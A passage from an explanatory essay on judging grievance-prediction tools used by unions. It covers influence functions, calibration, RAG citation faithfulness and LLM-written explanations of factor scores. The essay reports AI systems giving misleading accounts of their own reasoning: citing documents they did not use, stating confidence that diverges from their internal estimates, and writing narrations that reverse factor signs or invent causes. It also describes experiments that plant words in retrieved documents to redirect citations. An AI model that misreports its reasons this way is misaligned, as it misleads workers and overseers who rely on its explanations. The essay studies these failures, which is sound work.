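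*Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) describes how an argument in CATO proceeds. One side cites a precedent. The opponent can respond with a counterexample, which is a case at least as similar to the current one that was decided the other way. The opponent can also distinguish the precedent by pointing to a factor that helped the winner there but is missing from the current case, or to a new factor that hurts the side citing the precedent. That side can then play down the difference, for instance by naming another factor that makes up for it.

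Suppose the steward cites D. The employer can't distinguish it on the four recorded factors, because the only difference helps the member. If the employer cites E, the steward can reply that the employer in E met the deadline. F and G were about attendance, so the steward can distinguish those too. Only C, which had the same facts and failed, is a good argument against the member, but the vote gives E the same weight.

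Later researchers turned this practice into formal rules. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) sets out the philosopher John Horty's "result model", under which a precedent forces the same outcome in a new case if every difference between the two makes the new case at least as strong for the side that won. A case file is consistent if no decision in it breaks this rule. The union's file is inconsistent because A and C have identical facts and opposite outcomes, so the rule would force the present grievance both to succeed and to fail. The paper concludes that, in a similar conflict, the recorded facts alone leave the answer uncertain. The steward can use the precedent rule to find that C is the case she needs to read, whereas a vote would just average the conflicting outcomes.

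CATO was a teaching tool and did not predict outcomes. According to *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP* (2024), a later system, Issue-Based Prediction, added this ability by splitting a dispute into legal issues and predicting each one from past cases. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) points out that the traditional systems needed extensive manual work to encode legal knowledge. To use such a system, a union would have to decide which facts count as factors and then code every old award.

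*Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) suggests that a formal model of precedent could also reproduce and analyse an opaque predictor of case outcomes. Rudin's objection to imitations applies to such a model. "D succeeded, so this case should too" may be a sound legal argument, but it explains the prediction only if the software used D that way.

### Cases found after the prediction

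The invented tool calculates its 65% from its weights. If the screen also lists past cases A, B and C, a separate search found them. These cases may be well worth reading, and experiments have tested how people use such examples. But the supplier could change that search, or show only cases that agree with the prediction, and the tool would still return 65%.

A, B and C may have had some effect earlier, if they were among the records from which the tool learned its weights. To measure that effect, the supplier can remove a case, train the model again and compare the predictions. Researchers call this leave-one-out retraining. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that it usually takes too much computing, because each case needs its own training run. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result without retraining. For a training case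 z and a new case q, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula

influence of z on q = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. ∇L(z) lists how the loss on z would change with each of the model's adjustable numbers. H, called the Hessian, measures how sharply the average loss curves as those numbers change, and so how strongly the rest of the data constrains them. A positive result means that removing z would make the model worse on q. Dividing the result by the number of training cases gives approximately how much the loss on q would change.

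The influence estimate can be very accurate for a simple model. Suppose a model has only a constant and is trained on 400 grievances, half of which succeeded, so it predicts a 50% chance of success for everyone. If the supplier removes one success, the influence calculation estimates that the prediction will fall by 0.125 percentage points. Retraining the model without that case gives 199/399, a fall of 0.1253 points. The effect is so small that presenting that one case as the reason for the prediction would be misleading.

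The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum, where the loss rises in every direction. A small logistic regression usually meets that condition, but it also trains so quickly that the union's supplier could retrain it 400 times and skip the estimate. People need the estimate most for neural networks, which usually don't meet the condition, as Sindlinger and colleagues point out.

Even retraining a neural network without one example gives a noisy measure of that example's effect, because two runs on the same data can produce different models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) tested a related method on a small network trained on data about concrete. The correlation between the predicted and measured effects of removing one example was close to 0, but approached 90% when the researchers averaged over hundreds of runs. *LoRIF* (2026) reports a larger test on GPT2-small,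 an early language model. The researchers chose 50 training examples at random and trained 2,550 models, some with all the data and some with one example missing. Scores from one attribution method, LoGRA, had an average rank correlation of about 0.36 with the measured effects. That is better than chance, but too weak to support a claim that a particular case caused a prediction.

Removing a group of cases has a larger effect, which is easier to measure. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) describes a common way to score attribution methods, which is to remove random groups of cases, retrain the model several times without each group, and check whether the method ranks the effects correctly. A steward could similarly ask what the tool would predict for her own case without any of the missed-deadline grievances in its file.

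Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the most influential examples are ones a person would recognise as relevant. They trained one language model on a full set of text and another on the same text without any sentence they could find that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. For questions that only the first model got right, they looked at the ten training sentences with the highest influence scores. For one pattern ("there are few cars"), up to 86% of those sentences contained it. For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", the figure was only 30%, and for facts at most 35%.

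Many of the other sentences were less directly related. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for facts mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France. These were small models, each trained once, so the percentages may not carry over to larger ones. But a list of influential cases can clearly differ from a list of similar ones. If the union's screen shows the similar cases, it should include a note that they did not produce the estimate.

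### Cases that a language model cites

In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents and puts the best matches into a language model's prompt, with an instruction to answer with citations. *Debate-Feedback* (2025) calls retrieving precedents a mainstream way to help language models predict court judgments. A grievance tool that works this way might write, "This grievance is likely to succeed, as in case A."

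*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement. For the citation to be faithful, the document must also have had a causal effect on the statement. A model can instead answer from what it learned in training and then cite a document that happens to agree, which the paper calls post-rationalization. Checking the source won't reveal this, because the source does support the claim.

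To test for it, they copied a short phrase from a model's answer into a document that did not support the phrase, then asked the question again. The model was Command R+, which its developer had trained to cite sources. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was random, 57% if it was relevant but the first answer had not cited it, and 55% if the first answer had cited it for something else.

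Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model and added a control without the planted words. The control matters most for documents that the first answer had already cited. The model cited those in 100% of runs without planting, because the researchers had selected them for being cited, and in 79% to 90% of runs with planting. The original study had no such control, so its 55% is hard to interpret.

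For relevant but uncited documents, the control rate is 0 and the result is meaningful. Four planted words moved the citation for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 2.9% on a set based on web pages. In one case the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker, but its citation moved from an article about him to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. Three search agents, trained from the same base model with rewards for correct answers, showed no clear improvement.

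Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful, which I think goes too far. Their test measures how often planting matching words in a document can lead the model to cite it, but those words also give the document some apparent support for the claim. The test doesn't measure how many citations point to documents the model never used when nothing has been planted.

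Evidence from inside a model is consistent with the idea that matching words matter. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B simple factual questions with either a relevant or an irrelevant document, and swapped internal values between the two runs. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the document and the question. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences, so the citation may come from a process that runs in parallel with answering. This model and the one Khan and Bhuyan used are small and date from 2024, and newer models may cite differently.

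Formatting can also affect which documents are cited. *CITECHOICE* (2026) estimated that turning a document's prose into a bulleted list, without changing any words, increased citations by 6.7 percentage points. A past grievance might therefore appear as a reason partly because of how a clerk formatted it.

A more direct test is to remove a document and run the model again. *ProvenAI* (2026) does this for one question with ten retrieved documents. The answer cited exactly the right two, but removing one of them made little difference, while removing any of seven uncited documents changed the answer or its citations. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) applies the test to probabilities, which is closer to the grievance tool. The researchers removed news articles one at a time from a forecasting model's prompt, 1,303 times in all. The change in the forecast and the change in the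 written reasoning had a rank correlation of only 0.215. Noise may partly explain the low correlation, but a reader of the reasoning would often have misjudged which articles moved the forecast.

The past cases a language model retrieves can still affect its decisions. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) studies invented refund, warranty and claim requests under written rules. When a request was a close call, the decision shifted towards the recorded outcomes of similar past requests. In one model, the shift was tens of percentage points when the past requests were close variants of the new one. The facts of the same past requests pushed the decision the other way. A clerk's error in recording an outcome could therefore lead a model to make a wrong prediction and cite the mislabelled case.

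These effects are much easier to check than the influence of a training case, because the model doesn't have to be retrained. A supplier could add a button that reruns the prediction without case A, or with A's outcome reversed. If the estimate stays at 65% both times, A was not needed for the prediction, although this may be because B supports the same estimate.

### What the case file leaves out

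Even when past cases demonstrably produced a prediction, they may be a poor sample of disputes, because most disputes never reach a ruling. Of the labor cases the American Arbitration Association closed in 2024, the parties settled 39% and withdrew 33%, and arbitrators decided 28% (*2024 Labor Infographic*, 2025). Many other grievances end inside the workplace before anyone files for arbitration.

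Because the file leaves out cases that were settled or withdrawn, its success rate can be too low or too high. Suppose 20 past grievances involved a missed deadline. The employer settled ten of them on good terms, and the union won five of the rest and lost five. The file would show a 50% success rate, although 75% of the members got a good result. If the union had instead withdrawn those ten cases as hopeless, the file would still show 50%, but only 25% of the members would have won.

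Published awards may also be unrepresentative because either side can usually keep an award private. *How Representative Are Published Decisions* (Stieber, Block and Corbitt, 1984) compared 1,213 American arbitration awards about dismissals. The grievance succeeded at least in part in 49% of the awards published by one company and 70% of those published by another, compared with 56% of unpublished awards from Michigan. For dismissals over incompetence or negligence, the success rates were about 16% and 75% respectively in the two companies' reports, though each figure rests on only about 30 cases. In such cases, a nearest-neighbour tool would give a union opposite advice depending on which company's awards it searched.

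Both companies said that outcomes did not affect their choices. A discussant at the National Academy of Arbitrators thought the paper revealed more about the publishers' editors than about anything else. The awards are more than forty years old, so the percentages can't be applied to arbitration today, but the same kind of selection could affect any published collection. Levinson, O'Connor and Skiba assembled hundreds of awards for *Is Labor Arbitration Lawless?* (2022), and they say their data are more inclusive than earlier collections because they include unpublished awards.

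A union's own records may overrepresent its wins. If they include every win but only half the losses, a true success rate of 50% appears as 67%. The Wilson interval doesn't correct for this, because it accounts only for chance and assumes that the sample is representative.

Past cases described as "succeeded" can also have had very different outcomes. In the unpublished awards that Stieber and colleagues studied, 27% of successful grievances brought full back pay, and in 46% the worker got the job back with no back pay. A member deciding whether to accept a settlement needs to know what the workers in similar cases won.

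Cases with similar records can also differ in ways the records don't show. Stieber and colleagues found that grievances did better when only the union had a lawyer and worse when only the employer had one, but the invented tool does not record who had a lawyer. It also does not record how good the evidence was, so a vague witness statement looks the same as a strong one.

The steward should therefore read the award in C before relying on the 60%. C has the same four answers as the member's case, yet it failed. If the witness in C changed his story at the hearing, C is a weak argument against a member whose witness is reliable. If the arbitrator accepted the witness and excused the late letter, the steward needs an answer to that reasoning before her own hearing.

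## Checking confidence scores against outcomes

Reading the award in case C may change the steward's mind about one grievance, but to find out whether the tool's percentages are right in general, the union has to keep the scores and compare them with the outcomes. If the tool is well calibrated, about 65 of every 100 grievances it scored at 65% will have succeeded.

Suppose the union has outcomes for 500 scored grievances.

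| Confidence score | Grievances | Succeeded | Success rate | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65% | 200 | 104 | 52% | 13 points |
| 80% | 300 | 234 | 78% | 2 points |

Researchers usually summarise such gaps as expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the predictions into groups, called bins, by confidence score. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more cases:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × | success rate in bin b − average score in bin b |

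where n_b is the number of cases in bin b and N is the total. Here the result is 0.4 × 0.13 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.064, an average gap of 6.4 percentage points.

A low ECE doesn't make a score useful. Of the 500 grievances, 338 (67.6%) succeeded. A tool that gave every grievance a score of 67.6% would have an ECE of 0, but it wouldn't help anyone choose between cases. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) warn in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* that ECE can look deceptively low when a model's scores bunch near its average accuracy.

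Two other measures reveal the problem. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, with success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. The union's tool gets 0.210, and the constant 67.6% gets 0.219. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. The tool gets 0.64, and the constant gets 0.5, the same as random guessing.

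Chance can also produce a gap when there are few cases. A 13-point gap over 200 grievances is too large to be luck, but in a bin of 20 grievances scored at 65%, even a perfectly calibrated tool would be off by 8 or 9 points on average.

### Recalibrating on held-out cases

The supplier can often correct the scores without retraining the model. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that neural networks could become worse calibrated even as they made fewer errors, and that the simplest correction, temperature scaling, was often the most effective. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) describes this method as dividing the model's raw outputs by a single positive number T. The grievance tool's raw outputs are log-odds, so a T above 1 pulls every probability towards 50%.

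The supplier chooses T using held-out cases, which are past grievances that the model was not trained on. Training cases are unsuitable because the model has already adjusted to them, so its scores will look better on them than on new cases.

If the 500 grievances above are held-out cases, the best-fitting value of T is about 1.26, which changes 65% to 62% and 80% to 75%. The ECE falls only from 0.064 to 0.058, because the first group needed a large correction and the second hardly any. Fitting both a multiplier and a constant would match both groups exactly, but two adjustable numbers can always match two groups, so the supplier would need fresh cases to test whether the correction works.

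Most unions would have too few cases to check each score reliably. Estimating the success rate at one score to within 5 points takes about 350 grievances with roughly that score. A union that splits 100 held-out grievances into ten bins has about ten in each. Temperature scaling is still possible with so few, since it fits only one number, but it can't correct an uneven error like the one in the table.

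The file also goes out of date. If the union signs a new agreement or a new arbitrator takes over, the corrected scores still reflect the old cases. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites earlier evidence that improving calibration on familiar data does not necessarily improve it on different data. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a more hopeful example, in which extra training reduced the ECE of one kind of confidence score from 0.176 to 0.097 on familiar questions and from 0.305 to 0.182 on unfamiliar ones. Even so, the error on unfamiliar questions after training was slightly larger than the error on familiar ones before it.

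### What "79% accurate" means for one case

People often mix up three numbers. Overall accuracy is a single figure for a whole test, the share of predictions the tool got right. The confidence score is the tool's estimate for one case. The steward wants to know the chance that this particular prediction is right, which may differ from both.

3mpwrApp, a small project that predicts tribunal decisions for injured workers in Canada, publishes its own accuracy figures and deserves credit for disclosing its weaknesses. *How Accurate Are Outcome Predictions?* reports 79.0% accuracy on 3,756 held-out decisions. It then says that predictions of "Allowed" and "Dismissed" each have a 79% chance of being right.

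A tool's overall accuracy can differ from its accuracy on each type of prediction. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 test predictions about appeals. It predicts "allowed" 800 times and is right 680 times, and it predicts "dismissed" 200 times and is right 110 times. Its overall accuracy is 79%, but its "allowed" predictions are right 85% of the time and its "dismissed" predictions only 55%. A worker who applied the 79% figure to a "dismissed" prediction might drop an appeal that had a 45% chance of succeeding.

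The page contains evidence that not every prediction has a 79% chance of being right. The training data included 47,198 "Granted" cases and only 27 "Settled" ones, and the project describes its model as terrible at predicting settlements. The page also gives a 15–20% risk of error for predictions in the high-confidence band and 28–40% for those in the medium band. The project seems to assume that its confidence scores are calibrated, since the page doesn't report how often the predictions in each band were right. The project could count this using the decisions it already holds out.

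The project's comparison with official statistics lists a predicted success rate of 100% for appeals to Ontario's workplace insurance appeals tribunal, against an official rate of 65–73%. The project attributes the difference to limitations in its data, but a tool could produce a figure like this even with well-calibrated probabilities. If every appeal had a 70% chance of success, "allowed" would be the best guess each time. Counting those guesses would give a success rate of 100%, while averaging the probabilities would give the correct 70%. The official rate also provides a baseline for accuracy, because someone who predicted success in every appeal would be right 65–73% of the time.

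Even a calibrated score is an average over cases with similar records. 3mpwrApp's page describes two back-pain claims, one with five specialist reports and an employer's incident report, the other with only a family doctor's note. The model works from brief keywords, so it can't tell the claims apart. If the first claim had an 80% chance and the second 50%, a score of 65% for both could be perfectly calibrated and still mislead both workers.

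A supplier could avoid much of this confusion by printing the record next to the score: "Of 200 past grievances with this score, 104 succeeded." This matters because displaying a confidence score can change people's decisions.

### Three confidence scores from a language model

A large language model that reads the case file and predicts the result has no short list of weights to add up, so the supplier must get a confidence score another way. The model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. If the answer must be "succeed" or "fail", the supplier can use the probability of "succeed" as the score. The supplier can also ask the same question 20 times, with some randomness in the answers. If 13 of the answers predict success, the score is 65%. A third option is to ask the model for a percentage, and the model writes "65%".

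Researchers mostly test these scores on exam questions with known answers, where the score is supposed to be the chance that the answer is right. The outcome of a grievance, however, may be uncertain even to someone who has read everything about it. A model that correctly estimated a 65% chance of success might predict "succeed" all 20 times, for an agreement score of 100%. For forecasts, agreement can therefore measure how stable the prediction is without measuring how likely the outcome is.

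#### Token probabilities

A base model is trained only to predict text. Most models are then trained to follow requests, which is called instruction tuning. Müller and colleagues compared base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models (which write out long working before they answer) from five providers. After instruction tuning, many models put almost all the probability on one answer, whether or not it was right. Temperature scaling can't fix this, because it only works if the scores still separate likely answers from unlikely ones. Mistral's models were an exception. Among the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept their probabilities more spread out, while gpt-oss and Magistral did not.

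Confidence scores also depend on the prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five small open models and measured the probability of the same answers after different prompts. The average probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answers. The average ECE was about 0.31 both times, because the scores were mostly too low after the bare question and too high after the original prompt. A correction fitted with one prompt did not work with the other. A supplier who rewords the grievance tool's prompt therefore has to check the tool's calibration again.

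#### Agreement across repeated answers

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found that agreement among a base model's repeated answers is well calibrated, and they offer an explanation. Suppose a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time but is right on only 60% of such questions. Making that answer slightly less likely would improve its predictions of the training text. Training should make this easy improvement, provided the model can predict early on which answer it is likely to give. With written reasoning it can't, because the answer depends on working it has not yet produced. In their experiments, both instruction tuning and written reasoning broke the calibration.

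Müller and colleagues got a different result in a similar setting. They collected 685,000 responses to science and mathematics questions from up to 20 open models and compared four confidence methods on the same responses. Only agreement was well calibrated, even though the models were instruction-tuned or reasoning models and wrote out their working. They present this as an extension of Nakkiran and colleagues' finding, but it conflicts with the part of that finding about instruction tuning and reasoning. Differences in method may explain some of the conflict. Müller and colleagues asked about each multiple-choice option separately. One of their main measures is also the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which would be perfect even if confidence were always 20 points too high.

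*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) shows that a model can repeat a wrong answer as reliably as a correct one. Students on a graduate course asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models each question 50 times. On a set of difficult four-option science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of entries, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was that consistent in only 62% of entries, and 36% of its majority answers in those entries were wrong. The students wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions. Ding reran 48 questions with the versions recorded and again found that GPT-4.1 agreed with itself more than the smaller model but was no more accurate.

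#### Percentages in words

When language models rate their confidence, they mostly use a few round numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a confidence between 0 and 100. Each model's three most common answers made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68.4% of questions and was right on 79% of those. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 most often gave 95 and was right on 85% of those questions. Scores from smaller models can be much worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong.

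Some recent models do well. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private four-option questions, a quarter of them deliberately unanswerable without special access. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time would give a Brier score of 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as one human volunteer with internet access (0.105), but five models did worse than the random baseline. The paper stresses that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated. That claim is weak, because the top two Brier scores are equal to three decimal places and the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. Dai and Wang's results are stronger evidence, since the same Gemini model had the second-highest ECE of the six they tested. A good result on one set of questions may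 not carry over to another, let alone to grievances.

| Study and models | Token probabilities | Agreement | Stated percentage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kim and Kang, five small open models | 0.31 | not tested | 0.43 |
| Ding, GPT-4.1 mini, 50 questions | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Dai and Wang, GPT-5.2 | not tested | not tested | 0.08 |
| Dai and Wang, Gemini 3.1 Pro | not tested | not tested | 0.15 |

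The figures are expected calibration errors (ECEs), so lower is better. The rows use different questions, so only figures within a row are comparable. Ding's token measure is the probability the model assigns to the word "True" when judging its own answer, and the stated percentages cover only 39 of the 50 questions. The differences between Ding's three scores are too small to rank them with so few questions.

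None of the three is reliably best. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that stated percentages usually do worse than token probabilities in models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. But Kim and Kang found that changing the prompt used to measure token probabilities changed which of the two had the lower ECE in 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. The union's supplier would have to test all three on the union's past grievances, with the exact prompt that stewards will use.

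### Where a stated percentage comes from

Experiments on model internals suggest that a stated percentage has some estimate behind it, although the preference for 95 and 100 looks like a habit of wording. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 27B, a model made by their employer, Google DeepMind. They recorded the model's internal values just after its answer to a question on which it had stated low confidence, then copied them into a question on which it had stated high confidence. The stated confidence fell, although the text of the question and answer stayed the same.

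The values at that point explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 10% for token probabilities. So stated confidence seems to draw on an assessment that the model forms as it answers. But it distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than token probabilities did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found a sharper separation between accuracy and stated confidence in three families of smaller models. They could predict both from a model's internal values, but the two predictions relied on almost unrelated patterns in those values. When the model solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply, the patterns for high confidence and high accuracy pointed in opposing directions.

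These results are compatible, because a percentage can come from a real internal estimate that leaves out better information the model has. Kim and Kang found behavioural evidence of the same weakness. When they inserted an answer and asked a model how confident it was in that answer, correct answers scored only 5.6 points higher on average than plausible wrong ones, and in 22% of pairs the correct answer scored lower. On questions a model had got wrong, it rated its own answer about as highly as the correct one.

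*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence that even heavy prompt engineering does not close the gap between the confidence a model expresses and its internal confidence. Closing that gap would not guarantee calibration, because the internal confidence can itself be wrong.

### Calibration and the reasons on the screen

The formula for ECE uses only scores and outcomes, so if the supplier replaced every explanation in the grievance tool with the paragraph about eleven years of good service, the ECE would still be 0.064. A union could recalibrate the scores perfectly and still show reasons that played no part in producing them.

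A tool can also give faithful reasons for a bad score. It gives the present case a 65% chance of success, but only 52% of such grievances succeeded in the invented record. The factor scores still add up exactly to the tool's log-odds, so the list correctly explains an estimate that is too high.

Temperature scaling shrinks the scores in such a list but keeps their signs and order. With T at 1.26 and all past cases as the baseline, the estimate falls from 65% to 62%, the deadline's score goes from +0.84 to +0.67 and the prior warning's from −0.54 to −0.43. But if the supplier replaces 65% with 52% on the screen and leaves the factor scores alone, they will still add up to the original estimate, which the steward no longer sees. The supplier should recalculate the scores for the corrected estimate, or tell her that they explain the original one.

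A calibration check can also miss a dangerous pattern that a faithful reason would reveal. The pneumonia model that Lipton described could have passed such a check on the hospital's records, because the asthma patients in those records did die at a lower rate.

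## Comparing written explanations with the factor scores behind them

A list of factor scores would show the dangerous pattern in the pneumonia model as a negative score beside "asthma". A doctor who read a written explanation instead might never learn of it, because language models that put factor scores into words sometimes reverse the ones that contradict common sense.

First, the prediction model produces an estimate, and a method such as SHAP calculates the factor scores. The supplier then puts the scores into a prompt, and a language model writes the explanation. In *How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024), the prompt describes the data and the scoring method and gives the predicted probability. It also lists the four factors with the largest scores, with each factor's score, its value in the case being explained, and its average value.

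An explanation can be unfaithful because the language model misreports the scores or because the scores give a misleading picture of the prediction model. For example, the deadline's score is 0 when the baseline is late employers. The sentence "The missed deadline made no difference" matches that score, but the estimate would fall to 35% without the missed deadline.

### Checking rank, sign and value

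Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues automated the comparison between a narration and its scores. A second language model reads the narration without seeing the scores and records three things about each factor:

- its rank, meaning its place in the order of importance, whether it helps or hurts
- its sign, meaning whether it pushed the prediction up or down
- its value, meaning what the narration says about this case, such as "missed the deadline".

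A short program then compares these records with the original table. The accuracy for each check is the share of recorded entries that match.

With all past grievances as the baseline, the three largest scores in the running example are +0.84 for the missed deadline, −0.54 for the prior warning and +0.35 for the witness statement.

| Version | Sentence |
| --- | --- |
| Correct | The employer missed the deadline, which helps the member most; her prior warning comes second and counts against her; the witness statement comes third and helps her. |
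| Rank error | Her prior warning matters most and counts against her; the employer missed the deadline, which comes second and helps her; the witness statement comes third and helps her. |
| Sign error | The employer missed the deadline, which helps the member most; her prior warning comes second and counts against her; the witness statement comes third and counts against her. |
| Value error | The employer met the deadline, which helps the member most; her prior warning comes second and counts against her; the witness statement comes third and helps her. |

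The sign error could do the most damage, since a steward who believed it might not bring the witness. The value error looks absurd here because the factor is a yes-or-no answer. If the tool recorded the number of days late, a narration that changed 9 to 19 would look normal.

### Using the checks to correct the text

He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, used the checks to correct narrations as well as score them. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on each of five public datasets, which covered exam results, football awards, credit, diabetes and stroke. DeepSeek-V3-0324 then wrote 100 narrations with four factors each. The researchers repeated this four times and kept the worst set, to leave room for improvement.

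In that set, 31 of the 100 narrations contained at least one error. The ranks were right 90.0% of the time, the signs 95.8% and the values 99.0%. Each check covered 400 statements, so there were about 40 wrong ranks, 17 wrong signs and 4 wrong values. Rank errors usually come in pairs, because one factor can move up only if another moves down.

In the simplest design, a checking program identified the factor and the type of error, and a language model rewrote the narration. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of faulty narrations fell from 30 to 6 and then to 3. The count starts at 30 because the checker didn't always give the same result for the same text. He and Martens count three rounds, but the first only checked the original drafts, so there were two rewrites.

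That was the best of 25 combinations of five language models and five designs. The table covers three of the designs and shows how many of the 100 narrations the checker still counted as faulty after two rewrites.

| Language model | Told the type of error | Also told the correct answer | Also given style advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 8 | 25 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 10 | 24 |
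| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 14 | 7 | 24 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 | 5 | 41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 12 | 35 |

Supplying the correct answers helped the three models that had struggled without them, but style advice undid much of the improvement for every model. The advice came from another language model whose only task was to make the text flow. It sometimes recommended grouping the favourable factors together, which reads well but puts the factors out of rank order, and sometimes recommended reversing a factor's sign to fit common sense.

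The writer made the same kind of mistake without any advice. In one student's case, a lack of family support had raised the predicted chance of passing, but the narration described it as lowering that chance. A narration of the pneumonia model could contain the same error, and the doctor would then read that asthma had raised the patient's risk.

The 90% figure should be treated with some caution because the checker that guided the rewrites also scored them. He and Martens read the narrations it still rejected and found that some were arguably correct. Words such as "slightly" and "minor" left the order of importance unclear. Claude sometimes fixed this by writing "the second most impactful factor", which also helps a human reader. But the researchers didn't check the accepted narrations for errors. They relied on an earlier validation by Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, in which a different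 checker, based on GPT-4o, missed no errors.

Narrations covering eight factors were harder to get right than those covering four. Even with the correct answers supplied, GPT-5 raised rank accuracy on the eight-factor narrations only from 74.0% to 82.9%. A better first draft can matter more than repeated correction. When DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp wrote its own drafts, 98.0% of the ranks were right before any feedback.

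### Errors that the checks miss

The sentence "The employer missed the deadline, which helps the member most because arbitrators see lateness as a sign of a weak case" passes all three checks, but the explanation after "because" isn't in the scores. The scores would be the same if late employers lost because of poor records.

Explanations like this are common because suppliers ask for them. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues prompted the language model to suggest briefly why each factor might have had its effect. They call these suggestions assumptions and treat them as a matter of plausibility, outside their definition of faithfulness. The checker that He and Martens used also records the assumptions, but none of its three tests uses them.

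One narration explained a prediction in which a student's perfect attendance had counted against a pass. The style adviser suggested saying that the model "associates zero absences with other unmeasured risk factors". The random forest was given only the recorded factors, so the language model made this explanation up.

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to detect bad assumptions using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. "Exercise is unhealthy" had almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy". When He and Martens tried the method on their narrations, the results were not useful and they dropped it. Even a version that worked would favour familiar claims, and the claim about arbitrators sounds familiar whether or not it is true of this union's cases.

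The scoring rules leave other gaps. He and Martens count a missing value as correct, so a narration can avoid value errors by being vague. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues skip any factor that the prediction model doesn't have, so a narration's score would not fall if it added the member's eleven years of good service to three correct statements. The checks also ignore the size of each factor score, so a narration could call the deadline and the witness almost equally important, although one factor score is more than twice the other.

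### Testing the text against the prediction model

All three checks assume that the factor scores are right. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) avoid that assumption by testing the written explanation against the prediction model. Their system splits a draft explanation into claims, changes the relevant inputs and runs the model again. It removes or rewrites the claims that fail, and leaves out or hedges the ones it can't settle.

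The researchers tried the method on 41 questions about programs that had learned to play a survival game. A language model used each explanation to predict what the program would do in altered situations, and the researchers then ran the program to check the prediction. Explanations from a language model working alone led to correct predictions 14% of the time, although they scored 0.99 out of 1 for fluency. Asking that model to reconsider its draft raised the rate to 18%. Testing the claims raised it to 46%, but more than half of the predictions were still wrong.

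This kind of test would catch the grievance tool's claim that the deadline made no difference. The supplier should compare the estimates as well as the recommendations. Removing the witness lowers the estimate from 65% to 48%, but if the union pursues every case above 40%, the recommendation stays the same. Comparing only the recommendations would then wrongly reject the claim that the witness helps. Neither version could test the claim about arbitrators, because rerunning the tool doesn't show how arbitrators think.

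### Narrations that make the decision look justified

An explanation is most useful to people when the decision has gone against them. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, studied only such cases, using data on German loan applicants, Saudi employees, Portuguese school students and American law students. They trained a random forest on each dataset, leaving out protected attributes such as sex, race, age or health. From each dataset, they sampled 100 people whose predictions led to an adverse decision, such as a refused loan or, hypothetically, a denied promotion.

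Five language models described the top three factors in each case. The prompt stated the person's protected attributes, left them out, or replaced one with a false value. A sixth model extracted the factors' ranks, signs and values from these descriptions. The researchers read 100 of its extractions and found 94 completely correct. The table gives the accuracies for prompts that stated the true attributes.

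| Language model | Value | Sign | Rank |
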